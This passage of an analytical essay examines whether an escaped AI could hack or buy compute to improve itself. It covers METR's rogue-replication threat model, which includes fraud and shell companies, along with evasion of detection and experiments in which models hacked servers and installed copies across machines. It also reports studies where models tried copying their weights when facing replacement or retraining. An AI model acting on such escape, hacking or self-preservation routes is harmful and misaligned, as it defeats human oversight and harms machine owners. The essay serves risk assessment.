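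Theft would also have to be better than the alternatives. In the worked example, learning as much from experiments half the size has the same effect as doubling the hardware. Cunningham and colleagues also model a legal route, in which better AI increases economic output and the proceeds pay for more compute. This would be slower than a successful break-in, since chips take time to make and install, but the developer would have a strong incentive to help.

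### Data that an AI can't easily produce

Training also needs suitable data. Chan and colleagues cite a projection that the supply of internet text will grow too slowly to support even the current pace of progress after 2028. People may also struggle to write useful examples for an AI that is better than they are.

Developers already get round part of this problem with synthetic data, which AI systems produce themselves. A model might attempt a mathematics problem many times while a program checks its answers, and the correct attempts then become training material. The outside check is important because, as *Self-Improvement in Language Models* points out, a model without external feedback can't create information it doesn't already contain. Such a model may still improve, because models are often better at recognising a good answer than at producing one, so they can learn to give their best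 answers more often. Running a program or an experiment, by contrast, brings in information from outside the model.

This favours AI research over fields where results are slower to check. Tom Reed, a former researcher at the policy organisation GovAI, doubts that this covers enough of the job. In Transformer's *A data bottleneck could slow the superintelligence race*, he argues that much of the necessary knowledge, such as how to run an enormous computing cluster or coordinate dozens of research projects, exists only in people's heads. Even if every employee of the chipmaker TSMC wore a camera and explained what they were doing, he would expect months of recording, a failed first attempt and more months of work. Delays like this could stretch a takeoff by several years.

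Davidson replies that an AI could discover a way to learn from far less data. A teenager learns to drive in about 20 hours, while self-driving cars have needed vastly more practice, so it must be possible to learn much more efficiently. The teenager has already spent sixteen or seventeen years learning how objects move and how people behave, though, which weakens the comparison. The comparison also doesn't show that an AI would find the better method quickly. Davidson also expects money to help, and AI companies already spend billions of dollars a year on outside data. But Peter McIntyre, whose company builds practice environments for AI models, told Transformer that the work depends on a small number of experts, and that rushing it produces poor material.

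Seized servers could generate and check more synthetic data in mathematics and programming, but they couldn't supply skills that nobody has recorded. A break-in can also provide data directly, because servers hold private code, internal documents and research results that aren't on the public internet. An AI short of data might therefore value the files on a server more than its processor.

### Friction in large research projects

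Nathan Lambert, a language-model researcher, accepts that AI is speeding up AI research but expects much of the benefit to be lost. In *Lossy self-improvement*, a March 2026 essay in Interconnects, he predicts that progress will be closer to linear than explosive.

One of his reasons is that running more agents at once brings diminishing returns. A researcher may get a lot out of three or four AI agents, but few people can make good use of 30 or 40, and hardly anyone could think of 300 useful tasks a day. Putting an AI in charge may not solve this, since copies of similar models tend to come up with similar ideas.

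Lambert illustrates the limit with Amdahl's law, a rule from computer design. If a share p of a job can be divided among n workers, the whole job becomes faster by a factor of

1 / ((1−p) + p/n)

When p is one half, this is the same formula as in the worked example above, with n in place of L and compute fixed at 1, so the limit is again twofold. If 90% of the job can be divided, the limit is tenfold.

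Lambert also thinks the research AI can automate is too narrow. Agents are good at improving a single score, but a better score doesn't always make a model more useful, and the best researchers have to make many ideas work together. He compares the current excitement to the excitement about AutoML, a set of methods for automatically choosing a model's design and settings. AutoML was fashionable while he was a doctoral student from 2017 to 2022 but never changed how he did his job.

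The best reply to the Amdahl's law argument is that the share of work that needs people may keep shrinking. If it fell from 10% to 5%, the maximum speedup would rise from tenfold to twentyfold. Tadepalli estimates how quickly this share is shrinking from the length of the tasks AI can complete, measured by how long a skilled person needs for them. He calculates that each doubling of that length automates about 60% of the remaining human-only work. In his central estimate, the human-only share shrinks almost three and a half times as fast as an explosion requires. A shortage of tasks that AI could do was the only obstacle in 7% of his simulations, compared with 37% for slow efficiency gains.

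That estimate uses 96 test tasks with known human completion times. Lambert objects that such tests leave out the hardest part of research, balancing many goals that no single score captures. If he is right, the human-only share is shrinking more slowly than Tadepalli calculates. Evidence from complete research projects would be more useful here than longer test tasks.

People also decide who gets to use the chips. In Interconnects' *State of play of AI progress*, published in April 2025, Lambert argued that companies were unlikely to give AI researchers free use of billions of dollars' worth of scarce compute. An AI using stolen servers wouldn't need a manager's approval, so it could have a motive for theft even at a company with plenty of hardware. But Lambert considers these disputes over resources a fairly minor constraint, and stolen servers would do little about the larger ones. They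 would mostly run more copies of the same agents, and he expects diminishing returns from adding copies.

### The time a training run takes

Training a leading model can take three months or more, according to Chan and colleagues. If every improvement needed a new run of that length, there could be no more than about four rounds of improvement a year, however quickly AI researchers thought of new ideas. The length of the run is an example of the generation time in Ord's analysis. A takeoff lasting days would therefore have to happen without a full training run.

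Developers can shorten the wait in two main ways. They can keep improving the same model with further training and better software tools, without starting again. They can also use more efficient methods to train a model of a given ability in less time. If a new method halved the compute needed, a three-month run on the same chips would take six weeks. Chan and colleagues say it is unclear how far either approach can go. More efficient training also won't shorten a run if the developer uses the saved compute to build a larger model.

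More chips can also shorten a training run, so extra hardware could in principle relieve this limit. But scattered machines are poorly suited to full training runs, just as they are to near-frontier experiments. Seized servers would be more useful for testing tools and small adjustments to a finished model, but these quick improvements don't need a new training run anyway.

### Whether language models are the wrong path

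Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award for his work on neural networks, has long argued that language models won't reach human-level intelligence. They learn mainly by predicting text, and he thinks text contains too little of what people and animals learn by seeing and acting in the world. In his view, AI needs a different design that builds an internal model of the world and uses it to plan.

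If he is right, making language models more efficient would let developers run many more copies of a system that still couldn't do everything a human researcher can. More training on text would not fix this. The usual reply is that a language model only has to be good enough at research to discover the design for a superhuman system, even if it never becomes superhuman itself.

Transformer reports that people on both sides of the data debate broadly agree that human-level AI will need new discoveries. Davidson expects automated researchers to make these discoveries quickly, while Reed thinks inventing new approaches is what such researchers would be worst at. Lambert similarly expects AI to be very good at improving existing methods, but not to bring about the shifts that new kinds of AI would require.

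Recent progress counts somewhat against LeCun. Chan and colleagues say that the best systems now complete AI research tasks that take experts hours or days, whereas in 2023 they completed tasks that take experts seconds. In some situations, AI is also better than human experts at predicting which research ideas will work. That is useful evidence of judgement, but choosing between proposed ideas is easier than thinking of something like the transformer. Language models could still automate most everyday research and then stall at the step LeCun considers essential.

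Seized servers wouldn't fix a flawed design, though they could be used to test more new ones. But a language model might be good at hacking without ever reaching human-level intelligence, so LeCun's objection has little bearing on whether an AI could seize the servers.

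## How much computing power could be gained by hacking

Most of the computers an AI could break into would be of little use to it. Large language models need AI chips, and the typical server, which stores files or processes payments, doesn't have any. An ordinary processor can run a small model slowly, but it supplies almost none of the computing power a leading model needs.

Memory rules out many of the machines that do have AI chips. A model runs at a useful speed only if its weights fit in the chips' own memory, and an H100 has 80 gigabytes. DeepSeek V3, a model that anyone can download, has 671 billion weights. At one byte per weight, it needs at least nine H100s. Rounding each weight to half a byte reduces the minimum to five but makes the model somewhat less accurate. The 3-terabyte model in AI 2027 would need at least 38. The chips exchange data for every word the model produces, so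 they have to be in the same machine or joined by very fast cables.

The number of machines an AI hacks is a poor measure of the computing power it gains, because a single rack in an AI data centre might run more copies of a leading model at a useful speed than a million office laptops could.

### Who owns the world's AI chips

Chipmakers had sold about 20 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026). Epoch, a research organisation that tracks the inputs to AI, thinks only 12 to 16 million were running, because new chips take months to install. The total had tripled within the year, so today's figure is probably much higher.

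Epoch AI calculates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle, the five largest American data-centre operators, held 71% of this hardware at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) puts Google's holdings at about 5 million H100-equivalents. Chinese companies held just over 5% of the total, not counting smuggled chips.

Even if an AI couldn't get into the five giants' data centres, there would still be nearly 6 million H100-equivalents elsewhere. OpenAI and Anthropic rent almost all the chips they use, and many smaller companies rent from the same giants, so an AI could gain the use of some well-guarded hardware by breaking into a customer's account.

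Discussions of rogue AI often treat 10,000 H100-equivalents as a large operation. The table compares that amount with some legitimate holdings. The figures for OpenAI and SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) come from Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026), and OpenAI's could be off by a quarter or more. Colossus is xAI's data centre in Memphis.

| Holding | H100-equivalents | 10,000 as a share of it |
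|---|---|---|
| All AI chips sold by the end of 2025 | 20 million | 0.05% |
| Google's chips, end of 2025 | 5 million | 0.2% |
| Chips used by OpenAI, end of 2025 | 1.74 million | 0.6% |
| Chips used by SpaceXAI, end of 2025 | 615,000 | 1.6% |
| Colossus, March 2025 | 200,000 | 5% |

### METR's rogue replication model

The most careful public attempt to work out whether AIs could reach that scale is METR's *The Rogue Replication Threat Model*, from November 2024. It follows a population of AI agents that nobody controls through several steps:

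1. The weights of a capable model get out, because its developer publishes them, someone steals them or the model escapes.
2. Some copies begin to operate without human control.
3. They acquire money and compute, and use both to run more copies.
4. They avoid attempts to shut them down.
5. The population becomes large enough to do serious damage.

METR found no decisive barrier to large-scale replication. Much of its argument is about money, because an AI with an income can buy or rent hardware instead of hacking into it. Its main example is a common email fraud that tricks companies into sending payments to the wrong account. METR estimated that rogue AIs with 5% of that market would earn hundreds of millions of dollars a year. An AI can't legally sign a contract, but METR thought shell companies could get round basic identity checks. It also pointed to gaming graphics cards, which are sold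 in ordinary shops and which it estimated made up about 10% of the compute then available for inference.

At an assumed price of $2 per chip per hour, renting 10,000 H100s for a year costs about $175 million, which is within the income METR imagined. That price roughly fits OpenAI's reported spending of $16 billion on cloud compute in 2025, when its computing power grew from about 0.4 million to 1.7 million H100-equivalents. Epoch reports that rental prices have since risen by about 30%.

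METR found no decisive barrier to rogue AIs reaching 10,000 H100-equivalents, but that doesn't show they are likely to, and its researchers disagreed about whether they would. Each step is possible but could fail. For example, AIs that turned to fraud would compete with human criminals, who can use AI too. A group of agents on eight rented H100s would have to bring in about $140,000 a year just to pay for the chips, while competing with people running the same models for the same purpose.

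### What share of the world's chips rogue AIs could hold

People who take rogue AI seriously disagree about what share of the world's chips it could ever control. The share matters because the owners of the remaining chips can use AI to find rogue copies, repair security holes and do their own research.

One reason to expect a small share is that the five giants own most of the hardware. To hold 10% of all the chips sold by the end of 2025, rogue AIs would need 2 million H100-equivalents, more than OpenAI used. Without access to the giants' data centres, they would need about a third of all the other chips in the world. They would also have to keep growing quickly to maintain their share. The world's stock tripled in 2025, so a fixed holding of 10,000 H100-equivalents would have fallen from about 0.15% of the total to 0.05% during that year.

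Rogue AIs might gain a larger share because they could grow faster than the industry for a while. They start from almost nothing, and they can acquire existing chips without building factories or power stations. A population that doubled every two months would grow 64-fold in a year, while the world's stock of computing power would grow threefold. But this growth might not last once the machines that were easiest to take over and the most gullible sellers had run out, and a large rogue population would attract far more attention than a small one.

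A tiny share of computing power can still do damage. Chan and colleagues roughly estimate that OpenAI's chips could run 20 million AI researchers. At that rate, 10,000 H100s could run something like 100,000. That is well under 1% of what OpenAI could run, but it would be an enormous hacking or fraud operation.

### Training on 10,000 chips

Seized chips do much less for an AI that wants to build its own successor. Suppose 10,000 H100s are linked as well as they would be in one data centre, and each does 4×10<sup>14</sup> useful operations per second, about 40% of its top speed. Together they do

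10,000 × 4×10<sup>14</sup> = 4×10<sup>18</sup> FLOP per second

At that rate, the 2×10<sup>25</sup> FLOP used to train GPT-4 would take about 58 days. Training Grok 4, which xAI released in July 2025, used an estimated 5×10<sup>26</sup> FLOP, 25 times as much, and would take about four years.

A well-connected operation of this size could therefore reproduce a leading training run from 2022 in two months, but not one from 2025 in any useful time. The seized hardware would be far behind OpenAI's. On the same assumptions, all the chips OpenAI was using at the end of 2025 could do the GPT-4 run in 8 hours and the Grok 4 run in about 8 days, although no company gives all its chips to one training run.

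Better algorithms would shorten these times. If an AI found a way to get the same ability from a tenth of the compute, the four-year run would take about five months. An escaped AI could also train its own weights further instead of starting from scratch. That takes much less compute than a new run, though it may also bring smaller gains.

### Why scattered machines are better at running copies

Hacked machines would rarely all be in one building, but that makes little difference if the AI is only running copies of itself. Each copy needs the weights, its own group of linked chips and a small flow of text in and out. If the owner of one machine switches it off, the copies elsewhere keep working.

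In training, all the machines work on a single set of weights. Each one processes a batch of data and calculates how every weight should change. They must combine their results before starting the next batch, or they would end up with different models. Data centres connect their chips with links that carry hundreds of gigabits per second and respond within millionths of a second. A typical home connection can upload about 60 megabits per second, thousands of times less.

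Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025) estimates that combining one round of changes to DeepSeek V3's 671 billion weights over home connections would take about 8 days. The model's training had around 235,000 rounds, so the whole run would take about 5,000 years.

Researchers have found ways to cut this communication time. Each machine can process many batches on its own before combining results. With 500 batches between exchanges, the 5,000 years of communication would shrink to about ten. Machines can also send only the largest changes, rounded to a few bits each, and carry the remainder over to the next exchange. Epoch concludes that slow connections probably won't limit the size of such training runs any time soon.

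These methods waste some compute, because the machines' copies of the model drift further apart the longer they train separately. A run across eight sites needs about 1.5 times as much compute as a run at one site to get the same result. Extending that pattern, Epoch estimates that a run across 10,000 sites would need about six times as much. Nobody has tested these methods at anything like that scale.

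| Hardware | Run the size of GPT-4's | Run the size of Grok 4's |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 H100s in one data centre | 58 days | 4 years |
| 10,000 H100s at separate sites, with a sixfold penalty | Nearly a year | 24 years |
| All of OpenAI's chips at the end of 2025 | 8 hours | 8 days |

The middle row is a generous estimate, because a single H100 couldn't hold a model of that size during training. The AI would have to seize chips in groups of eight or more, or else split the model across machines, with each machine passing its results to the next.

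In *Agora*, Avraham, Shevchenko and colleagues (2026) tried the second approach with volunteers. They trained a model with 8.6 billion weights over 40 days on 330 machines, most of them with consumer graphics cards and home or office connections. Their system split the model into seven slices and compressed the data passing between them about a hundredfold. For each unit of computing power, it processed 63% as much text as a group of H100s in a data centre, even though machines left the network 607 times.

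That is impressive for scattered hardware, and it counts against the view that only data centres can train language models. But the run used only about 2.6×10<sup>22</sup> FLOP, estimated by the usual rule of six operations per weight for each fragment of text. At the same pace, those machines would take about 85 years to complete a training run the size of GPT-4's.

A larger run needed much better machines. *Covenant-72B* (Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues, 2026) describes a model with 72 billion weights, trained over ordinary internet connections by an average of 17 participants at a time. Sharing results took 70 seconds after every 20 minutes of work. On standard tests the model performed about as well as Llama 2, which Meta had trained in its own data centre and released in 2023. However, each participant was expected to bring at least eight of Nvidia's B200 chips, which are newer and faster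 than the H100. Good algorithms made up for the slow connections, but each site was still a powerful AI server. An intruder would have to find machines like that, which owners have the most reason to watch.

Scattered machines are better suited to reinforcement learning, a later stage of training in which the developer adjusts the weights to favour a model's successful attempts at problems. The model can make these attempts on machines anywhere, and only the adjustment needs closely linked chips. Prime Intellect, a company that builds decentralised training systems, used more than 800 machines to improve a model with 32 billion weights this way. The machines producing attempts supplied four times as much compute as those doing the training. A seizure loop is more plausible here than in full training runs, provided the AI has at least one good cluster and a program can score the skill it wants.

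Epoch calculates that the largest decentralised training runs had used about a thousandth of the compute used to train Grok 4. Their compute had been growing about 20-fold a year, compared with fivefold for the leading developers. At those rates, they would catch up in five and a half years. Epoch doubts this will happen this decade, because volunteers would have to contribute far more hardware than any similar project has attracted. The largest so far, Folding@home, used volunteers' computers to simulate proteins. It peaked at 2.4×10<sup>18</sup> FLOP per second, about 60% of what the 10,000 H100s in the example would provide.

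Hacking could in principle add machines that no volunteer would offer. But we can't tell from the cloud companies how well that would work. Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI's power problem?* describes a single training run across a dozen sites thousands of kilometres apart, but those sites are enormous data centres that would belong to the developer or its partners.

### What botnets and cryptocurrency miners have taken

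Criminals have used other people's computers for decades, and their record helps show how much computing power an AI might gain by hacking. The U.S. Department of Justice's *911 S5 Botnet Dismantled and Its Administrator Arrested in Coordinated International Operation* describes a botnet, or network of hijacked computers, that according to an indictment included millions of home Windows computers between 2014 and July 2022. Investigators linked it to more than 19 million internet addresses. The FBI's director called it probably the largest botnet ever.

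Its operator allegedly sold criminals the use of the victims' internet addresses, not their computing power, so that the criminals' fraud seemed to come from ordinary homes. That uses very little of each computer's capacity, which may help explain why the network lasted eight years. An owner would be more likely to notice a home computer running a language model day and night, because it would be hot, slow and noisy.

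The botnet's income is a better guide to the compute it could have provided. According to the indictment, its operator earned about $99 million from 2018 to July 2022, or $22 million a year. If he had spent all of it on renting H100s at $2 per chip per hour, he could have run about 1,250 continuously, an eighth of the 10,000 in METR's debate. To rent all 10,000, METR's imagined fraud business would have to be several times as profitable as this botnet, which was one of the biggest in history.

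Cryptojacking is a closer precedent because the thief wants the computing power itself, to mine cryptocurrency. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Crypto Influencer Sentenced to Prison for Multi-Million Dollar “Cryptojacking” Scheme*, Charles Parks defrauded two cloud companies of more than $3.5 million worth of computing between January and August 2021 and used it to mine nearly $1 million in cryptocurrency. At the same assumed price, $3.5 million would pay for about 300 H100s over those eight months. The 58-day GPT-4 run on 10,000 chips would cost about $28 million, about eight times what Parks took.

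Parks kept this going for months, even though the companies asked about his unusual usage and unpaid bills. In August 2025, four years after the scheme ended, he received a sentence of a year and a day. The court record supports both sides. One person with fairly modest skills got a useful amount of computing, and the companies were slow to stop him. But the amount was small by the standards of AI training, and the growing debt was bound to attract attention.

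In another case, SecurityWeek's *Hacker Behind $2 Million Cryptocurrency Mining Scheme Arrested in Ukraine* reports the arrest of a man suspected of using hacked cloud accounts to mine about $2 million in cryptocurrency, starting in 2021. The cloud company took the matter to Europol, the European police agency, in January 2023. The suspect reportedly created more than a million virtual machines, the software-defined computers that cloud companies rent out, which works out to around $2 mined per machine. Many virtual machines can share one physical server and exist for only a short time, so a million of them could represent quite a small amount of hardware.

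Thieves have also begun to find large groups of AI chips, which none of the cases above involved. eSecurity Planet's *ShadowRay 2.0 Exploits Ray Vulnerability to Hijack AI Clusters* describes a campaign to mine cryptocurrency on clusters that run Ray, a program for spreading AI work over many machines. Security researchers first noticed such attacks in March 2024 and found a new wave in November 2025, when more than 230,000 Ray servers were reachable from the internet. That figure counts every exposed server, whether or not it was hijacked, and many may have had no AI chips. Still, the campaign is the best evidence that AI hardware is sometimes poorly protected and that intruders can return after the first warnings.

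These precedents come from court records, which cover only people who got caught, so a thief who took more or hid better might never appear in them. But cryptocurrency mining gives thieves a direct reason to take as many graphics chips as they can. If 10,000 H100s were easy to steal and keep, miners would probably have stolen that many already, and a theft that large would be hard to miss.

### Electricity, detection and replacement

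An H100 can draw about 700 watts, and Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* estimates that a data centre uses roughly twice as much power as its chips alone. Running 10,000 H100s at full speed would therefore take about 14 megawatts, as much as 11,000 average American homes use. If the chips were all in one place, they would need an industrial power connection, and the electricity company would know about it. Spread over 1,250 servers with eight chips each, the load comes to 11 kilowatts per server, which the operators of a large data centre would barely notice if the chips were usually busy.

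The owner would notice the lost computing more easily than the electricity use. An eight-chip server rents for more than $11,000 a month at the assumed price, so its owner has a good reason to find out why paying customers can't use it. Idle hardware is easier to take, but a machine that suddenly starts running at full power every night also looks unusual.

Owners can respond to a break-in by disconnecting the machine, restoring its software and changing its passwords. To keep 10,000 chips, an AI would have to replace the ones it lost. If it kept each chip for a year on average, it would need about 27 new ones a day. If owners recovered them after a month, it would need more than 330 a day, and after a week, more than 1,400. Each new break-in could also be noticed, so faster detection makes further growth riskier too.

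Training would be more fragile than running copies. In smaller experiments, Avraham and colleagues found that results got worse when fewer than about 85% of the machines took part in combining their weights, though training recovered once the system dropped the missing ones. Losing a few servers a day wouldn't stop such a run, but a cloud company could do more harm if it found a pattern the servers shared and removed a fifth of them in one afternoon. The volunteers' network also relied on the company behind it to host central services that admitted new machines and saved progress. Police took down 911 S5 by seizing over 70 servers and 23 internet domains, without having to clean every infected home computer.

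Governments would find it harder to oversee AI training if it no longer needed big data centres. *Distributed and Decentralised Training* (2025) points out that centralised training is easy to detect and in the hands of a few organisations, and that methods needing less communication between computers could change both. This matters more for human developers avoiding regulation than for an AI on hacked servers, because the owner of a hacked server can still see what the server is doing. But decentralised training would remove one way outsiders might notice a rogue training run.

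### Whether a more capable AI could get past these limits

Nearly all the evidence on theft comes from human criminals, and a more capable AI might do much better. Unlike Parks, who had to sleep and spent his gains on a Mercedes, an AI could watch thousands of machines at once, notice when an owner became suspicious and put all its income into more hardware. It might find weaknesses faster than security teams could fix them. It could also develop smaller models that fit on ordinary graphics cards, or training methods that need even less communication. Either would let it use machines that are now useless to it.

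This argument is right that the limits aren't fixed, but greater skill would loosen some more than others. It would help most with avoiding detection and making money, where past results show only what people managed to do. It would help with memory and slow connections only as far as better algorithms allow, and developers could use similar algorithms on their millions of chips. It would hardly change the supply of electricity or the number of chips in existence in the short run. Owners would also have capable AI, and far more compute to run it on.

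Stolen compute can produce a more capable AI only if an AI is first capable enough to steal a large amount of it and keep it for months. If a system close to today's could hold 10,000 chips for that long, the seizure loop could start much earlier than if the task required a far superhuman system, in which case the loop couldn't be what made that system superhuman. Tests of whether current models can copy themselves give evidence about the first steps, but holding thousands of machines against people who want them back is much harder.

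Many of these limits would not apply to chips that are already in one place. An AI working inside its developer's data centre might use chips there for unapproved purposes. Taking 5% of Colossus as it was in March 2025 would provide 10,000 chips without slow internet links between them, and the extra electricity would go unnoticed in an already enormous bill. Preventing this depends more on whether the developer monitors how its own chips are used than on the security of the world's servers.

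## Experiments on AI systems copying themselves to other machines

*Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (Air, Volkov and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes an AI's capability to copy itself when told to from its propensity to try unprompted. A model with the capability but not the propensity is dangerous mainly if a person orders it to spread, while the rogue AI in the popular story needs both.

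Most experiments measure whether an AI system can copy itself, which is easier to test than whether it would do so without being told to. Researchers instruct the model to copy itself to another machine, then check whether a working copy appears there. A full copy includes the model's weights, the software that runs them, and an agent program that lets the model type commands and see the results.

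### Copying to a machine the AI could already use

In *Large language model-powered AI systems achieve self-replication with no human intervention*, Pan, Dai and colleagues (2025) tested 32 AI systems built on models that anyone can download. They told each system to copy itself to a second machine and gave it a valid login. Each system had ten attempts, lasting up to two hours for the larger models. An attempt succeeded if the copy ran separately from the original and answered a message.

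Eleven of the 32 systems succeeded at least once, and the best two succeeded in seven attempts out of ten. A model with about 14 billion weights, small enough to run on a mid-range personal computer, succeeded in three out of ten. The task took some problem-solving because the researchers deliberately left necessary programs off the list of software to install. But the systems never had to break into a machine, and the two machines were isolated sections of one physical server.

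OpenAI and Google DeepMind had recently reported that their models could complete only a few of the steps involved in replication. Because those models ranked higher in general ability than the ones in this experiment, Pan and colleagues argued that the companies had failed to bring out their models' abilities. This may partly explain the different results, but the tasks also differed. For example, OpenAI's tests of acquiring resources involved a bitcoin wallet, while Pan and colleagues gave the models they tested the login.

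RepliBench, a set of tests that Black and colleagues published in 2025, separately scores the skills an AI needs to copy itself: obtaining resources, getting hold of the weights, installing them on new hardware and staying there. Air and colleagues report that Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored above 50% on 15 of the benchmark's 20 groups of tasks, where the score is the chance of succeeding at least once in ten tries. This measure is generous because a model that succeeds in only 7% of single tries has a 52% chance of at least one success in ten, and an AI may not get ten tries if a failed break-in alerts the owner.

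The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, found that success on its replication-related tasks rose from about 5% in 2023 to about 60% in 2025. These rates are for separate tasks, not a whole replication. If a replication took five tasks in a row, with a 60% chance of success at each, the AI would complete all five about 8% of the time. *SOCK* (2025), another set of tests, grades models by how far they get with replication and persistence.

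Anthropic and OpenAI have meanwhile given replication less weight in their safety rules. Anthropic once treated it as a reason to require stricter safeguards, but according to Air and colleagues, the 2026 version of its policy no longer lists replication among the abilities that trigger them. OpenAI has moved replication to a category that doesn't delay a model's release.

### Breaking in before copying

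Air and colleagues at Palisade Research, a group that studies dangerous AI abilities, combined breaking in and copying in one test. They told an AI agent to get into a test server through a flaw in its web application, obtain a login and install a working copy of a model there. Once a run began, the agent had to find the flaw and work out how to transfer and start the model without human help. A run counted as a success if the new copy answered requests.

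The researchers tested closed models, which people can use only through the developer's servers, and open-weight models, which anyone can download. The table shows the results for the first target.

| Model | Runs | Refusals | Working copies | Success rate without refusals | Success rate in all runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 | 36 | 0 | 2 | 6% | 6% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 43 | 6 | 6 | 16% | 14% |
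| Claude Opus 4.6 | 40 | 4 | 29 | 81% | 72% |
| GPT-5 | 50 | 3 | 0 | 0% | 0% |
| GPT-5.1 | 127 | 42 | 0 | 0% | 0% |
| GPT-5.4 | 82 | 46 | 12 | 33% | 15% |
| Qwen3.5-122B | 124 | 77 | 9 | 19% | 7% |
| Qwen3.5-35B | 26 | 1 | 0 | 0% | 0% |
| Qwen3.6-35B | 31 | 0 | 4 | 13% | 13% |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 59 | 11 | 16 | 33% | 27% |

Air and colleagues leave out refusals, which makes sense for measuring capability because a model that refuses may still be able to do the task. Refusals are also weak protection in an open-weight model, since anyone with the weights can train it to stop refusing.

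The difference between Opus 4, released in May 2025, and Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, is far too large to be due to chance. With 36 runs each, the true rate could plausibly be as high as 18% for Opus 4 and as low as 65% for Opus 4.6. GPT-5.4 and the much smaller Qwen3.6-27B tied, but their true rates could differ, since either could be anywhere from about 20% to 50%. The open-weight models also used different agent programs and handed the copying to a second agent, whereas a single agent did everything in the closed models' runs.

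The step-by-step results show that the Claude models improved mainly at installing the copy. Opus 4 gained full control of the target in all 36 runs, but it transferred the weights in only 8 and produced a working copy in 2. Opus 4.6 gained control in 35 of its 36 runs and produced a working copy in 29. Moving a very large file and getting a model to run are ordinary tasks for a software engineer, so general progress in programming probably helps. Training a model to refuse hacking wouldn't remove this ability.

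The researchers deliberately made the break-in easy. Each target had a single planted flaw that was easy to exploit and none of the firewalls or monitoring that a company would normally use. It also stored a login where real web applications rarely keep one, which saved the agent a step. The researchers told the agent which machine to attack and made sure that the machine had suitable chips and enough disk space. The 81% success rate therefore does not show how often the agent would succeed against a randomly chosen server on the internet.

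Air and colleagues reply that AI is getting better at hacking regardless of their experiment, which mainly shows what can happen after a successful break-in. That is a fair defence. The experiment is good evidence that the difficulty of installing a copy no longer reliably stops the best models, but it adds little to what we know about how well they can break into well-defended machines.

The closed models had no access to their own weights, so the researchers gave them those of Qwen3.5-122B to install, and they copied that model instead of themselves. A copy made by Opus 4.6 would have Qwen's abilities and so be much worse at spreading than Opus 4.6. On the same target, Qwen3.5-122B succeeded in 19% of runs and Opus 4.6 in 81%. To copy itself, Opus 4.6 would need its own weights, which are on Anthropic's computers, and probably much more hardware at the destination.

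### From one copy to the next

The open-weight models copied their own weights, so Air and colleagues could test whether a copy would make further copies. They saved successful copies of Qwen3.5-122B and set them to attack a second and then a third target, each with a different flaw. Without refusals, the copies succeeded in 9% of runs against the second target and 6% against the third.

The model refused in none of 114 runs at the second target and in 327 of 421 at the third. Its weights were the same throughout, so the difference must come from the instructions or other details of the set-up. The refusals evidently did not come from a stable objection to breaking into computers.

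In a more realistic version, the researchers rented four machines from cloud companies in Canada, the United States, Finland and India. They gave Qwen3.6-27B one instruction on the Canadian machine and left it alone. It broke into the American machine, installed itself and passed the instruction on to the copy, which did the same to the next machine. The chain reached all three targets in 2 hours and 41 minutes. The last copy was working when the researchers ended the experiment.

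This single success shows that such a chain is possible, but not how often one would work. For Qwen3.5-122B, the three success rates are 19%, 9% and 6%. Multiplying them gives about a one-in-a-thousand chance of three successes in a row with one attempt at each target, even if the model never refuses. An AI that could try again after failing, or attack several machines at once, would do better.

### Why copying speed alone is misleading

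Three steps in 161 minutes is about 54 minutes a step. Suppose that every copy, including the original, made another copy each time 54 minutes passed. After t minutes the number of copies would be

N = 2<sup>t/54</sup>

A day has room for almost 27 doublings, which would turn one copy into more than 100 million.

In the experiment, each machine in the chain attacked only the next one, so three steps produced three new copies, whereas doubling at each step would have produced seven. A single chain that continued at the same speed would add about 27 copies in a day.

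The calculation also assumes that every attempt succeeds. If a fraction p of attempts succeed, the average number of copies grows by a factor of 1 + p in each round instead of doubling. With 54-minute rounds and an unlimited supply of targets, the results after a day are very different:

| Success rate per attempt | Average number of copies after one day |
|---|---|
| 100% | More than 100 million |
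| 33% | About 2,100 |
| 6% | About 5 |

The supply of targets is also limited. Qwen3.6-27B ran on a chip with 80 gigabytes of memory in this experiment, and 100 million such copies would need several times as many chips as the 20 million or so H100-equivalents sold by the end of 2025. The AI would run out of targets long before it had taken over all of those chips, because it could use only machines that were reachable from the internet, had a suitable chip and had a flaw it could exploit.

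The number of vulnerable machines limits how far an AI can spread, and the speed of copying affects how soon it reaches that limit. If there were 10,000 vulnerable machines, an AI that doubled perfectly would fill them all in about 12 hours. If each copy took twice as long to make, it would need about 24 hours.

The AI would also have to find exploitable servers with suitable chips. Air and colleagues skipped this step by naming the target, and they think it is probably the main bottleneck outside the laboratory. Their infrastructure also made copying easier. The weights of the larger Qwen model take up 119 gigabytes, which would take more than four hours to upload from a home connection at a typical speed of 60 megabits per second. In some runs, the agent downloaded the same weights from Hugging Face, a public website for sharing models, instead of sending the file, but this is possible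 only for models whose weights are public.

Fast copying would still matter to defenders. Air and colleagues report that each replication took 30 to 60 minutes, and cite a 2024 finding by the security company Mandiant that organisations typically took ten days to detect an intruder. An AI that spread undetected for ten days could have far more time than it needed to take over a small supply of vulnerable machines. But Mandiant's figure covers intrusions in general, and owners would probably notice sooner if someone else were using their most expensive chips.

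The number of suitable machines may also grow, because the two smaller Qwen3.6 models in the experiment are no larger than what Epoch AI expects to fit on a high-end gaming graphics card.

### Whether models try without being told

Criminals and governments could build a more adaptable kind of computer worm with an AI that copies itself only when told to. But the popular story requires the AI to decide to spread on its own. The UK AI Security Institute saw no spontaneous attempts at replication in its tests, even as models became more capable.

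In other experiments, models tried to copy themselves after researchers gave them a reason to. Air and colleagues cite a 2024 study by Meinke and others in which leading models sometimes tried to copy their weights to another server when told they were about to be replaced. In an experiment by Greenblatt and others, Claude 3 Opus did so in 35% to 80% of trials after training on documents that said its developer would retrain it to comply with harmful requests, compared with 0.5% in the comparison group. Models can therefore try to copy themselves, but researchers had to create the conditions that led to these attempts.

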